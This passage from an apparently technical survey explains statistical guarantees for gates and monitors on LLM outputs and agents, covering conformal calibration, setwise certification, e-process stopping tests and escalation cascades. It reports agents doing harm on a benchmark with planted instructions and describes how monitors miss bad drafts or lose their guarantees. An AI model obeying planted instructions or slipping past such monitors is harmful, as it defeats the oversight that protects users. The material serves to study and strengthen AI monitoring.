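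Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 logged episodes from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. Without a gate, harm occurred in 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 episodes and 22.5% of the Qwen3 episodes. They compared calibration on episodes with calibration on the share of executed steps that were harmful. At a 5% target for Qwen2.5, the step-based gate had a harmful-step rate of 2.7%, but harm still occurred in 13.3% of episodes, the same as with no gate. The gates calibrated on episodes kept average harm below the target. The step-based gate also differed in that it used only the current action, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibrating on episodes rather than steps.

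In doing so, they greatly reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. G-CARB's scorer reads only the earlier records that connect to the proposed action, but a gate that read the same number of random records did about as well on AgentDojo. At the 5% target, the random-record gate stopped 51.5% of Qwen2.5 episodes, and the agent completed 16.8% of tasks, down from 43.6% without a gate. For Qwen3, it stopped 99.2% of episodes, which makes the agent useless at that target.

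### Certifying the options before the model chooses

All of these calibrations depend on the model that produces the drafts. If the company replaces it, the new model may make mistakes that the monitor misses more often, and the company has to calibrate again.

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when a guarantee can hold for any model. Their field is robot control, where a gate checks the actions a planner proposes. The chance of a false acceptance grows with each retry, so checking each proposal separately is not enough. If its errors are independent, a test that accepts 5% of bad actions has a 92% chance of accepting at least one bad action out of fifty.

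Wan and colleagues instead fix the whole set of permitted actions before the model chooses. Suppose an agent has to email a salary file. The gate first lists the addresses that may receive it. The agent can then propose any address any number of times, but the system sends the file only to a listed address and otherwise uses a safe fallback. They call the gate setwise sound at level $\bar\alpha$ if the probability that the list contains any bad option is at most $\bar\alpha$.

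A guarantee that holds for every possible model requires setwise soundness and nothing more. An agent can do harm through a permitted action only if the list contains a bad one, so the probability of such harm is at most the probability that the list contains a bad action. The two probabilities are equal for an agent that knows which actions are bad and chooses one whenever it can. Retries, a new model version or a hostile planner cannot raise the risk above this bound.

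The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to send the file and its own claims cannot loosen the list, for example through a rule that skips the check when the agent reports high confidence. Over a longer task, the probabilities of failure at each step add up, so 50 steps at 0.1% each allow a total risk of up to 5%, plus any risk that the fallback fails.

The requirement is far harder to meet for free text. The permitted set is every answer the monitor would accept. The policy assistant's monitor accepts 40% of wrong drafts, so that set almost always contains wrong answers. Setwise certification suits actions a gate can list or check by rule, such as recipients, file paths or payments below a limit.

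### When safe and unsafe cases look alike

Even a perfect procedure for drawing up the list can't make up for missing information. Suppose a colleague named Dana may receive the salary file while she works in personnel, but she may have moved to another department this morning. Let $\delta$ measure how well the gate can tell the two situations apart. It is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to anything the gate might observe. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the probability that the list contains a bad option when Dana has moved, and $\beta$ the probability that the list omits her when she has not. Wan and colleagues prove that

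$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1 .$$

The probability that Dana's address is on the list must be at most $\bar\alpha$ if she has moved, and is $1-\beta$ if she has not. The gate decides using only its observations, so these two probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$. This proves that $1-\beta\le\bar\alpha+\delta$.

If the directory entry is the same in both cases, $\delta$ is zero. A gate that limits the risk to 5% must then leave Dana off the list at least 95% of the time, even when she is entitled to the file. If $\delta$ is 0.5, it must leave her off at least 45% of the time. A better threshold or more calibration data cannot lower these minimums, but a new source of information can, such as a live query to the personnel database. The system can also avoid having to tell the two cases apart by allowing only actions that are safe in both, such as sending the file to the head of personnel.

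Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for average risk. If a share $p$ of cases that look alike are harmful, a gate that keeps harm to a fraction $\alpha$ of these cases must block at least $1-\alpha/p$ of the harmless ones. With $p$ = 20% and $\alpha$ = 5%, it must block at least 75% of them. This is lower than 95% because the 5% is an average over harmful and harmless cases, whereas Wan and colleagues' limit applies to bad actions alone.

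### Predicting how many draws are safe

A retry limit doesn't have to be the same for every prompt. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many times a system can sample a given prompt before the model produces an unsafe response. Let $T$ be the number of the first unsafe draw. Their method computes a lower bound $\hat L(x)$ from the prompt $x$ alone, calibrated so that

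$$P\left(T\ge \hat L(X)\right)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha$ = 10%, the first $\hat L(x)-1$ draws are all safe for at least 90% of prompts. If draws were independent and each had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the largest bound that meets this guarantee would be 11, since ten draws are all safe with probability $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4%. The method assumes that prompts are independent of each other, but not that draws from the same prompt are.

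The difficulty is that unsafe responses are rare. If the operator draws 100 responses to a prompt and all are safe, $T$ is unknown except that it is above 100. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues adapt the methods of survival analysis that deal with it:

1. Train a model to predict the quantiles of $T$ for each prompt. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number of draws by which one such prompt in ten would have produced something unsafe.
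2. Decide at random, before sampling, which calibration prompts to sample and how many draws each one gets. The draws go up to a chosen predicted quantile, or to a cap if that is lower.
3. Give each sampled prompt a weight equal to one over its probability of selection, so that the sampled prompts stand in for all of them.
4. Use the weighted data to estimate how often $T$ falls below each predicted quantile, and choose the highest quantile level for which this estimate, there and at every lower level, is at most $\alpha$.

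Poorly chosen selection probabilities can produce large weights, which make the estimate noisy and weaken the formal guarantee. The guarantee falls short of $1-\alpha$ by an amount that grows with the largest possible weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees about 87% if no weight exceeds 1, but only about 72% if weights can reach 10.

The method did better in tests than this worst case. Davidov and colleagues ran it on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentence openings, with the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They generated about 30 million completions and used an automatic classifier to label the toxic ones. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target at every sampling budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds. An uncalibrated model gave bounds that were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating draws missed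 the coverage target when the budget was small.

Davidov and colleagues suggest using the bounds to set usage limits. The company could adapt the bounds to its retry loop by redefining the event as a wrong draft that the monitor accepts. If it allows at most $\hat L(x)-1$ attempts on each request, a wrong release can occur only when $T$ is below $\hat L(x)$, so a valid bound with $\alpha$ = 5% would keep the released-and-wrong rate within 5%. A request with a bound of 1 would get no attempts. The limit is cautious because the loop often releases a correct answer before it reaches a wrong one that the monitor would accept. It is also expensive to calibrate, because the company's staff would have to label accepted drafts well beyond the point where the loop would normally stop.

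The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so the company could not single out the requests with the highest bounds, allow them many retries, and assume that the 5% holds within that group. Some of those requests will have high bounds only because the prediction model is wrong about them.

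## Stopping a generation early with sequential tests

Most of the gates described so far act only on a finished draft. A monitor can also score each token, reasoning step or tool call as it appears, so the gate can stop the run at any point. Stopping early saves computation and limits how much harm an agent can do or how much of a bad answer a user reads. But repeated scoring also gives the monitor many chances per run to raise a false alarm.

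Suppose the company turns its policy assistant into an agent that files leave requests in up to twenty steps. A probe flags 10% of the steps in good runs and 40% in bad ones. For now, assume the flags within a run are independent. The company wants to stop at most 5% of good runs.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary statistical test uses a fixed sample size. The company would choose a step in advance, count the flags up to that step, and stop the run if a good run would have at least that many flags no more than 5% of the time. Stopping would require two flags at step 3, four at step 10, and five at step 20.

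Each of these tests is valid if the company runs only that one. If it tests after every step and stops at the first failure, it stops 9.1% of good runs within twenty steps. A run that would pass at step 20 may already have failed at step 3. If runs could go on forever, every good run would eventually fail. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values are generally not valid when the data determine when to stop.

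The company could solve this by calibrating on the highest score in each run, as with the whole-task monitors described earlier. Or it could accumulate evidence across steps in a way that stays valid however often the company checks it.

### Likelihood ratios and Ville's inequality

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation in a bad run divided by its probability in a good one. For a flag it is 40%/10% = 4, and for a step without a flag it is 60%/90% = 2/3. The evidence against a run starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by the corresponding ratio.

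| Step | Probe | Multiply by | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flag | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | no flag | 2/3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | flag | 4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | flag | 4 | 42.7 |

For a 5% false alarm rate, the limit is 1/0.05 = 20, so the gate stops this run after the fourth step.

The limit works because the average ratio in a good run is exactly 1:

$$0.1\times 4+0.9\times\tfrac{2}{3}=1 .$$

In a good run, the expected evidence after the next step equals the current evidence, whatever has happened so far. The evidence is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the run is bad. If the run is good, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large sum is evidence that the run is bad.

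An e-process is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 at any stopping time. Here the hypothesis is that the run is good. Every non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, because choosing when to stop cannot raise its expected value above 1.

Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work in 1939, bounds the probability that an e-process $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$:

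$$P\left(M_t\ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\alpha .$$

To prove it, choose a maximum number of steps $N$. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$, or $N$ if it never does. At $\tau$ the evidence is at least $1/\alpha$ if there was an alarm, and at least 0 if there was not. Therefore

$$1\;\ge\; E[M_\tau]\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{alarm by step } N).$$

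Multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the bound, which does not depend on $N$. It therefore holds for runs of any length, and the gate can check the evidence after every step.

The bound is loose for short runs. In this example, the gate stops only 2.4% of good runs within twenty steps, partly because the evidence often jumps well past the limit of 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact equation for runs of limited length. An operator who can compute its terms can use a limit below $1/\alpha$. Here the company could lower the limit to 16, which two flags in a row at the start of a run would reach, and still stop only 3.6% of good runs.

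Ville's inequality doesn't bound missed detections. With the limit at 20, the gate stops 64% of bad runs within ten steps and 87% within twenty. If the probe flags fewer steps in bad runs than the company assumed, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the gate catches fewer bad runs. If the probe flags less than about 23% of steps, the evidence tends to shrink even when the run is bad.

### How correlated flags break the guarantee

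The flags don't have to be independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a similar test and requires only that the probability of another event never exceed the assumed rate, whatever has happened so far. For the leave agent, this means the chance of a flag in a good run must never rise above 10%.

Clustered flags violate this condition. Suppose 10% of good runs involve an unusual type of leave that triggers the probe at every step, and the other good runs never trigger it. The probe still flags 10% of all steps in good runs. But in the runs it flags, each flag is certain to be followed by another, so the evidence quadruples at every step and reaches 64 at the third. The gate stops all of these runs, so the false alarm rate is 10%, twice the limit.

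The company could correct for this by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of scores:

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{bad}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)} .$$

In the clustered example, the probability of three flags in a row is 0.4³, or 6.4%, in a bad run and 10% in a good one. The evidence after three flags is the ratio of these probabilities, which is 0.64 instead of 64. This ratio is a valid e-process however strongly the scores depend on one another, as long as both sets of probabilities are right. With a real monitor, the company would have to estimate them.

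### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, estimate the ratio from labelled runs. Their method works with any monitor that scores each step:

1. Split the labelled runs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a classifier for each step $t$ that predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If $\hat g_t$ is the predicted probability of success and $\hat\pi$ is the share of runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives the estimated ratio

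$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi} .$$

3. Compute $\hat M_t$ at every step of each successful run in the second half, and record the highest value that each run reaches.
4. Sort these maxima and set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest. Choose the smallest $k$ for which the binomial sum used earlier to set false alarm thresholds is at most $\delta$.
5. In use, stop a run as soon as $\hat M_t$ exceeds the threshold.

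With 100 successful runs in the second half, and $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the threshold is the second-highest maximum.

The fourth step replaces Ville's limit of $1/\alpha$, which is valid only if the average ratio in a good run is at most 1. An estimated ratio may average more than 1, and small errors compound over successive steps. If the leave agent's probe flagged 15% of the steps in good runs instead of 10%, the average ratio would be 1.17. After twenty independent steps, the average evidence against a good run would be about 22 instead of 1.

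Setting the threshold from calibration runs avoids this problem because it treats $\hat M_t$ as an ordinary score. A run triggers an alarm exactly when the maximum of $\hat M_t$ over the run exceeds the threshold, so each run counts as one case and the earlier binomial argument applies. A poor estimate of the ratio can reduce detection but can't invalidate the false alarm guarantee. However, the guarantee requires new runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs. If good runs became much longer, their maxima would tend to be higher, and the false alarm rate could exceed the target.

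This calibration is needed even when a monitor reports accurate probabilities of success. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the rest have a 50% chance. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because nearly half of the successes come from the large group with poor odds. The false alarm rate is therefore about 50%, though an operator might expect the 1% threshold to keep it below 1%.

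E-valuator was tested on six datasets of mathematics problems and other questions, using three agents. The monitors were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The table gives results for a target of at most 40% false alarms on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Stopping rule | False alarms | Failed runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the raw score falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
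| Estimated ratio, Ville's limit (relaxed at the last step) | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator kept its false alarm rate within the target on all six datasets, while the rule based on Ville's limit exceeded the target on four. A 40% false alarm rate would be too high for most products, but the same pattern held at other targets.

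Stopping early also lost some correct answers. On the MATH competition problems, one setting of E-valuator saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. The methods that used the monitor's raw scores saved less than 2% of the tokens at a comparable accuracy.

### One threshold or accumulated evidence

Schirmer and colleagues tested whether accumulating evidence is worth the extra complexity by comparing four monitors that received the same scores and calibration data. Two stopped a run when any one score crossed a calibrated threshold. One of these had an average guarantee from conformal risk control, and the other had a high-probability guarantee. The remaining two were versions of E-valuator, one with the calibrated threshold and one with Ville's limit.

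| Data | Unit scored | Source of the score | Did false alarms stay within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% correct) | reasoning step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | yes, for all four |
| MATH, solutions by Mistral-7B-Instruct (26% correct) | reasoning step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | no for E-valuator with Ville's limit, at targets of 5% and 10% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming, conversations with people trying to elicit harmful output | conversation turn | Llama Guard | yes, for all four |
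| FineHarm, single responses | token | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for this task | yes, for all four |

The violation on Mistral is expected, because the limit assumes an exact ratio and this version uses an estimate. At strict targets this version also caught the most wrong solutions, but by exceeding its allowed false alarm rate. The calibrated version of E-valuator and the high-probability single threshold caught about as many as each other.

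The single thresholds raised alarms earlier on every dataset. On the mathematics problems, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the E-valuator monitors took much longer. However, Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over the bad runs that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches extra runs late looks slower even if it catches the others just as early.

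These results differ from those of Sadhuka and colleagues, whose single threshold detected no more failures than E-valuator. The quality of the monitors may explain the difference, though neither paper tested this directly. A single threshold is enough if one bad step produces an extreme score, but a weak monitor's scores may have to be combined over several steps. The results on the harm datasets fit this explanation. On FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, the single thresholds detected the most, and detection came close to 100%. On the red-teaming conversations, where Llama Guard was less accurate, the calibrated version of E-valuator detected the most, though less than 80%.

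The source of the scores mattered more than the choice of stopping rule. The drop in detection described earlier, when scores came from the model's own token probabilities instead of the external verifier, affected all four monitors. Schirmer and colleagues scored each step by its least probable token, which worked better than the other ways they tried to combine token probabilities. Measures that used the model's full distribution over possible next tokens did no better.

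Schirmer and colleagues instead calibrated the single thresholds on bad runs of the mathematics problems, and the missed detection rate stayed within its target. At strict targets, the monitors raised many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions.

### What sufficiency certificates certify

Sequential tests can also stop a model once it has reasoned for long enough. A sufficiency certificate is a statistical guarantee that further generation is unnecessary, but the methods' definitions of "unnecessary" don't require the answer to be correct.

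*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares the model with a deliberately weakened version of itself. For the policy assistant, the weakened version could be the same model without the policy documents. The information lift of a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the full model to its probability under the weakened one, with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. The system stops generating when a measure of accumulated lift crosses a limit.

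High lift means the extra information made the text much more probable. An outdated policy document can give high lift to a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the system stopped after the model had confidently written that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis.

To measure premature stops, Shihab and colleagues let the model continue. They counted a stop as sufficient if the final answer stayed the same and the text ended at a complete sentence. *ESTAR* (2026) likewise defines a safe stop as one where the early answer matches the answer after full reasoning. Under both definitions, stopping on a wrong answer can count as sufficient or safe if the model would have kept that answer.

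Across six benchmarks, between 13.2% and 22.7% of all outputs had high lift but a wrong answer. On three of the benchmarks, Shihab and colleagues also required a complete sentence and approval from a simple verifier before stopping, which reduced the share of such outputs from 18.5% to 10.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tried stopping as soon as a verifier approved the answer. With this rule, 89.2% of answers were correct, compared with 76.8% for the lift-based rule, but it used about 40% more tokens per answer.

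Even the 10% limit on premature stops is an experimental result on these benchmarks, not a proven bound. The proof assumes that the system overestimates the variance of the lift, and Shihab and colleagues chose the size of this safety margin by experiment. With a 10% target, the rate of premature stops was 11.2% to 14.7% without the margin and 6.9% to 9.8% with it. The published algorithm also adds each token's lift to the running average before comparing the two, but the proof requires an average of earlier tokens only.

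Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid labelled data altogether. After each paragraph of reasoning, their system makes the model give a provisional answer and measures how many times in a row that answer has stayed the same. It then updates two e-processes of the form

$$E_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1+\lambda_i\phi_i).$$

In the first process, $\phi_i$ is positive when the stability score is above its slow-moving average, and in the second, when the score falls. The bet $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1/2 and depends only on earlier steps. If the expected value of $\phi_i$, given the past, is never above zero, each factor averages at most 1 and Ville's inequality applies. The system answers early if the first process reaches its threshold and abstains if the second does.

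The first process tests the hypothesis that stability doesn't tend to rise above its recent average. Rejecting it is evidence that the model is settling on an answer, which happens with wrong answers as well as right ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their error level doesn't bound the probability of a wrong answer, and recommend adding a calibration step where a strict bound is needed.

The method can still be a good way to save computation. In tests on twelve combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks, it reached 57.4% accuracy using at most half the tokens. The best version of Conformal Thinking, which sets its stopping thresholds from labelled examples, reached 44.1% with 50 calibration examples. Without early stopping, accuracy was 72.6%. When the systems could stop early only to answer and not to abstain, the difference between the two methods was much smaller, at 56.7%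 to 54.5%.

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, test repeated samples instead of a single chain of reasoning. Their test stops drawing answers once it has enough evidence to certify that a particular answer, chosen in advance, is the model's most common one. The evidence that the chosen answer is more common than a given rival rises when the chosen answer appears and falls when the rival does. The test also allows for popular answers that have not yet appeared. It controls the probability of a false certificate as long as the draws are independent and come from the same distribution.

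On an emergency-room benchmark, CITE certified an answer in at least 98% of cases with one model, after about twelve samples on average. This helps decide when to stop a majority vote, but Ota and colleagues state that certifying an answer does not show that it is correct. If the policy assistant gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, CITE will quickly and validly certify that answer as the most common one.

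The operator can bound wrong answers only by calibrating the stopping rule on answers labelled right or wrong. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes one such method, Thought Calibration, which trains probes on a model's activations and sets the stopping threshold with learn then test. The company can also calibrate early stopping the way it calibrated the retry loop, by freezing the stopping rule and labelling the answers that the whole system releases on its calibration requests.

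## Escalating to a stronger checker or a person

The company's gate can pass each doubtful draft to someone in the personnel office instead of abstaining or resampling. The reviewer either approves the draft or writes a new answer. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the company's 5% limit has to cover their errors as well as the gate's.

### How errors add across stages

Suppose the gate releases 800 of 1,000 drafts and sends the other 200 to a reviewer. Of the released drafts, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer gives 20 wrong answers.

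| Stage | Requests answered | Wrong answers | Share of its answers that are wrong | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 2% |
| Reviewer | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 4% |

The figures in the last column add up because each request gets its answer at one stage only. If stage $k$ answers a share $q_k$ of all requests and a share $r_k$ of those answers are wrong, the released-and-wrong rate is

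$$R=\sum_k q_k r_k .$$

This holds even if the monitor and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes.

The company can certify the cascade the same way it certified the retry loop, by running all 1,000 calibration requests through both stages and counting the wrong final answers. The table shows 40, which is few enough for the average guarantee, which allows 49, but too many for the guarantee with 95% confidence, which allows 38.

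### Why a reviewer's usual error rate does not apply

Testing the reviewer on ordinary drafts would be easier, but the result would be misleading. Suppose the reviewer approves one wrong draft in five and makes no other mistakes. Since 12% of ordinary drafts are wrong, the reviewer would give a wrong answer to 2.4% of ordinary requests. The company would expect the escalated fifth of requests to add only about 0.5 percentage points of error.

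The actual figure is 2 points, because escalated drafts are wrong much more often than ordinary ones. The gate released only 20 of the 120 wrong drafts, so the other 100 are among the 200 that reach the reviewer. The reviewer approves one in five of those 100.

The reviewer's one-in-five miss rate may also rise or fall. If the monitor mainly catches obvious mistakes, the reviewer will miss fewer. If it mainly escalates questions on which the policy is unclear, the reviewer will probably miss more. The company therefore has to measure the reviewer's errors on escalated cases under a normal workload.

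The same problem arises when the second checker is a model. Suppose a misuse gate blocks a request only if two classifiers both flag it. The first flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, and the second flags 95% and 1%. If their errors are independent, the gate has a false alarm rate of 0.1% but misses 9.75% of attacks. The first classifier misses 5%, and the second clears another 4.75%. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that two classifiers built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second instead repeated every mistake of the first, the extra check would leave the false alarm rate at 10%.

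### Calibrating on the cases that survive

Suppose the company adds a larger model, with its own score and threshold, between the monitor and the reviewer. The rank argument applies to this threshold only if the company calibrates it on requests that the monitor would have escalated.

Reusing the same calibration requests for both thresholds can break exchangeability, because the draft whose score sets the monitor's threshold is always escalated, while a new request is not guaranteed to be. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for decisions made in stages in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, using inventory planning as their example. The effect is small when scores are fixed. In their worked example with 40 calibration cases, a success rate that should have been at least 25% was 24.4%.

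The damage can be much larger if the company also retrains the second monitor on those cases, because the monitor may then give them unusually good scores. Yang and colleagues prove that each reused case can make a difference of one place in the ranking. With no fresh cases, no finite threshold is valid in the worst case.

Their remedy is to set aside a separate group of calibration cases for each stage. The company runs each group through the earlier stages, whose thresholds are already fixed, and calibrates the new stage on the cases that remain. In an escalation cascade, these are the requests that every earlier stage escalated.

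If a stage's threshold has to hold for a share $\beta$ of survivors, it needs at least $\beta/(1-\beta)$ of them, rounded up. This is 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. To get $m_k$ survivors at a stage that only a share $a_{k-1}$ of requests reach, the company needs about $m_k/a_{k-1}$ requests. Yang and colleagues add these up to get a minimum for the whole sequence,

$$N\ge(1-\eta)\sum_k\frac{m_k}{a_{k-1}},$$

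where $\eta$ is the probability of too few survivors that the operator will tolerate at each stage. The table applies the formula to a cascade in which each stage escalates a fifth of what it receives, leaving out the factor $1-\eta$.

| Stage | Share of requests that reach it | Survivors needed for 95% | Calibration requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 20% | 19 | 95 |
| 3 | 4% | 19 | 475 |
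| Total | | | 589 |

These numbers are necessary but not sufficient. With 95 requests, the second stage gets 19 survivors on average, but often fewer. To have a 95% chance of at least 19, the company needs about 130 requests. Guaranteeing a false alarm limit with 95% confidence would take far more, about 590 requests for the second stage alone, because it requires 59 acceptable survivors and only 100 of the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example were both correct and escalated.

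Yang and colleagues ran simulations with ten stages and 300 calibration cases in total. In about two-thirds of runs, at least one stage had too few survivors to set a threshold. With 1,200 cases, this never happened. They also show that if all the scores are fixed before calibration, the operator can safely reuse survivors by leaving out the case that set each threshold. The calibration set then only needs to be large enough for the most demanding stage.

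### Compositional Conformal Risk Control

A cascade can also have a separate error budget for each stage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, tested this with three language models of increasing cost. Each model answers the question and releases its answer if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise the next model tries. The procedure has four steps:

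1. On one set of labelled questions, divide the total budget $\alpha$ among the stages in up to eight different ways, and find thresholds that fit each division.
2. On a second set, choose the version with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy, and freeze it.
3. For each stage $k$, run the whole cascade on a separate set of $n_k$ questions and count the wrong answers $m_k$ released at that stage. The stage passes if $(m_k+1)/(n_k+1)\le\alpha_k$.
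4. Use the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise switch to a fallback chosen in advance.

The budgets are proportional to weights:

$$\alpha_k=\alpha\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_k=u_k\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_k}}\cdot(1+e_k).$$

Here $u_k$ favours cheaper models, $p_k$ is the share of questions that reach the stage, and $e_k$ is the error rate among the answers the stage releases. Including or omitting each factor gives the eight divisions.

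Sun and colleagues prove that the expected rate of wrong releases, averaged over certification sets, is at most $\alpha$. This average counts a failed certification as zero error, so a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a stage has an error budget of 5% but actually contributes 8 percentage points of error. With 318 certification questions, it passes if it releases at most 14 wrong answers, which happens about 1% of the time. Its average error is far below 5% because it almost always fails certification, but it still contributes 8 points whenever it passes.

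An operator who wants 95% confidence can replace the check in step 3 with the exact binomial test. Each stage's test can use the full 5% chance of error, because if the total exceeds $\alpha$, at least one stage must exceed its own budget, and the operator can deploy the cascade only if that stage passes by mistake.

Separate budgets show which stage needs work, but one stage cannot use another's unused budget. On GSM8K, the three checks added up to 18.2%, below the total budget of 25%, but the cascade still failed because the last stage released one wrong answer too many for its own 3.1% budget.

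The main experiments used a total budget of 45% and 300 test questions per benchmark. The table compares the cascade with a version that had one overall check and with its middle model, GLM-4-9B, answering every question alone.

| | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases, separate budgets | 16.7% | 23.7% | 35.0% |
| Wrong releases, one overall check | 18.0% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
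| Wrong answers, GLM-4-9B alone | 15.0% | 13.3% | 30.7% |
| Cost of GLM-4-9B alone, relative to the cascade with separate budgets | 85% | 95% | 97% |

Separate budgets reduced wrong releases by four to six questions out of 300, which could be due to chance. GLM-4-9B alone was cheaper and more accurate than the cascade on all three benchmarks, and it met the 45% limit without a gate. The experiments therefore show that the procedure works but give little reason to use this cascade. The tightest budgets that passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. The guarantee does not hold if an operator tries several budgets and keeps the tightest one that passes.

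The bound also leaves out some answers that users see. When no model is confident enough, the cascade returns the most confident answer it already has, and the loss for that answer is zero even if it is wrong. This happened on only three GSM8K questions, but all three answers were wrong. An operator can fix this by abstaining at the end of the cascade or by counting those answers as releases.

### Bounds that leave out the stronger checker's mistakes

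*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) bounds the accuracy a system loses by not sending every question to the stronger model. In its test on multiple-choice questions, a cheaper model scores the options, and the system keeps those within $\lambda$ of the highest score. If only one option is left, the system releases it. Otherwise the stronger model chooses from the list. An error counts toward this loss only if the stronger model would have been right and the correct option is missing from the list. A larger $\lambda$ can only add options to the list, so conformal risk control applies.

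The experiments used GPT-4.1-nano as the cheap model and GPT-4.1 as the stronger one on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The figures are averages over 30 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

| Policy | Correct answers | Questions sent to GPT-4.1 | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano alone | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| 20% budget | 67.2% | 34.3% | $0.23 |
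| 10% budget | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 |
| 5% budget | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

With a 10% budget, 23.4% of answers were wrong, which is within the guarantee of at most 10 points above GPT-4.1's own error rate of 16.7%. At the three budgets shown, the system was about two to three points more accurate than one that chose between the models at random for the same cost. At a 25% budget, it was about one point less accurate than the random system.

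To turn this into a limit on all wrong answers, an operator can add the stronger checker's error rate on ordinary requests. That is the right rate because the method compares the system with one that sends every request to the stronger checker. The stronger checker has to answer every calibration request, which is expensive if the checker is a person.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single threshold to decide whether to release an answer or take another action, such as abstaining or escalating. One of its scores measures how closely an answer agrees with others sampled for the same question. The loss is the severity of the error if the answer is released, and zero otherwise. For the policy assistant, a bound on this loss would cover the monitor's 2 points of error but not the reviewer's 2.

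| Method | What the bound limits | Errors after escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | wrong answers released at any stage | counted, except in fallback answers |
| Overman and Bayati | accuracy lost compared with always using the stronger checker | the stronger checker's own mistakes do not count |
| Pang and colleagues | severity of errors in answers the gate releases | not counted |

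Only the first of these bounds resembles the company's 5% target, and even that one needs the fallback answers added.

### A budget for escalations

The company can limit how often it escalates the same way it limits errors, but without needing labels. Suppose the personnel office can review at most 20% of requests. Raising the monitor's threshold never increases the number of escalations, so conformal risk control applies. The company picks the lowest threshold at which the gate escalates at most 199 of the 1,000 calibration requests, since (199 + 1)/1,001 is just under 20%.

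The error budget sets the highest threshold the company can use, and the escalation budget sets the lowest. If the lowest is above the highest, no threshold satisfies both budgets. The company then needs a better monitor or more reviewers, or it has to abstain on some of the doubtful requests.

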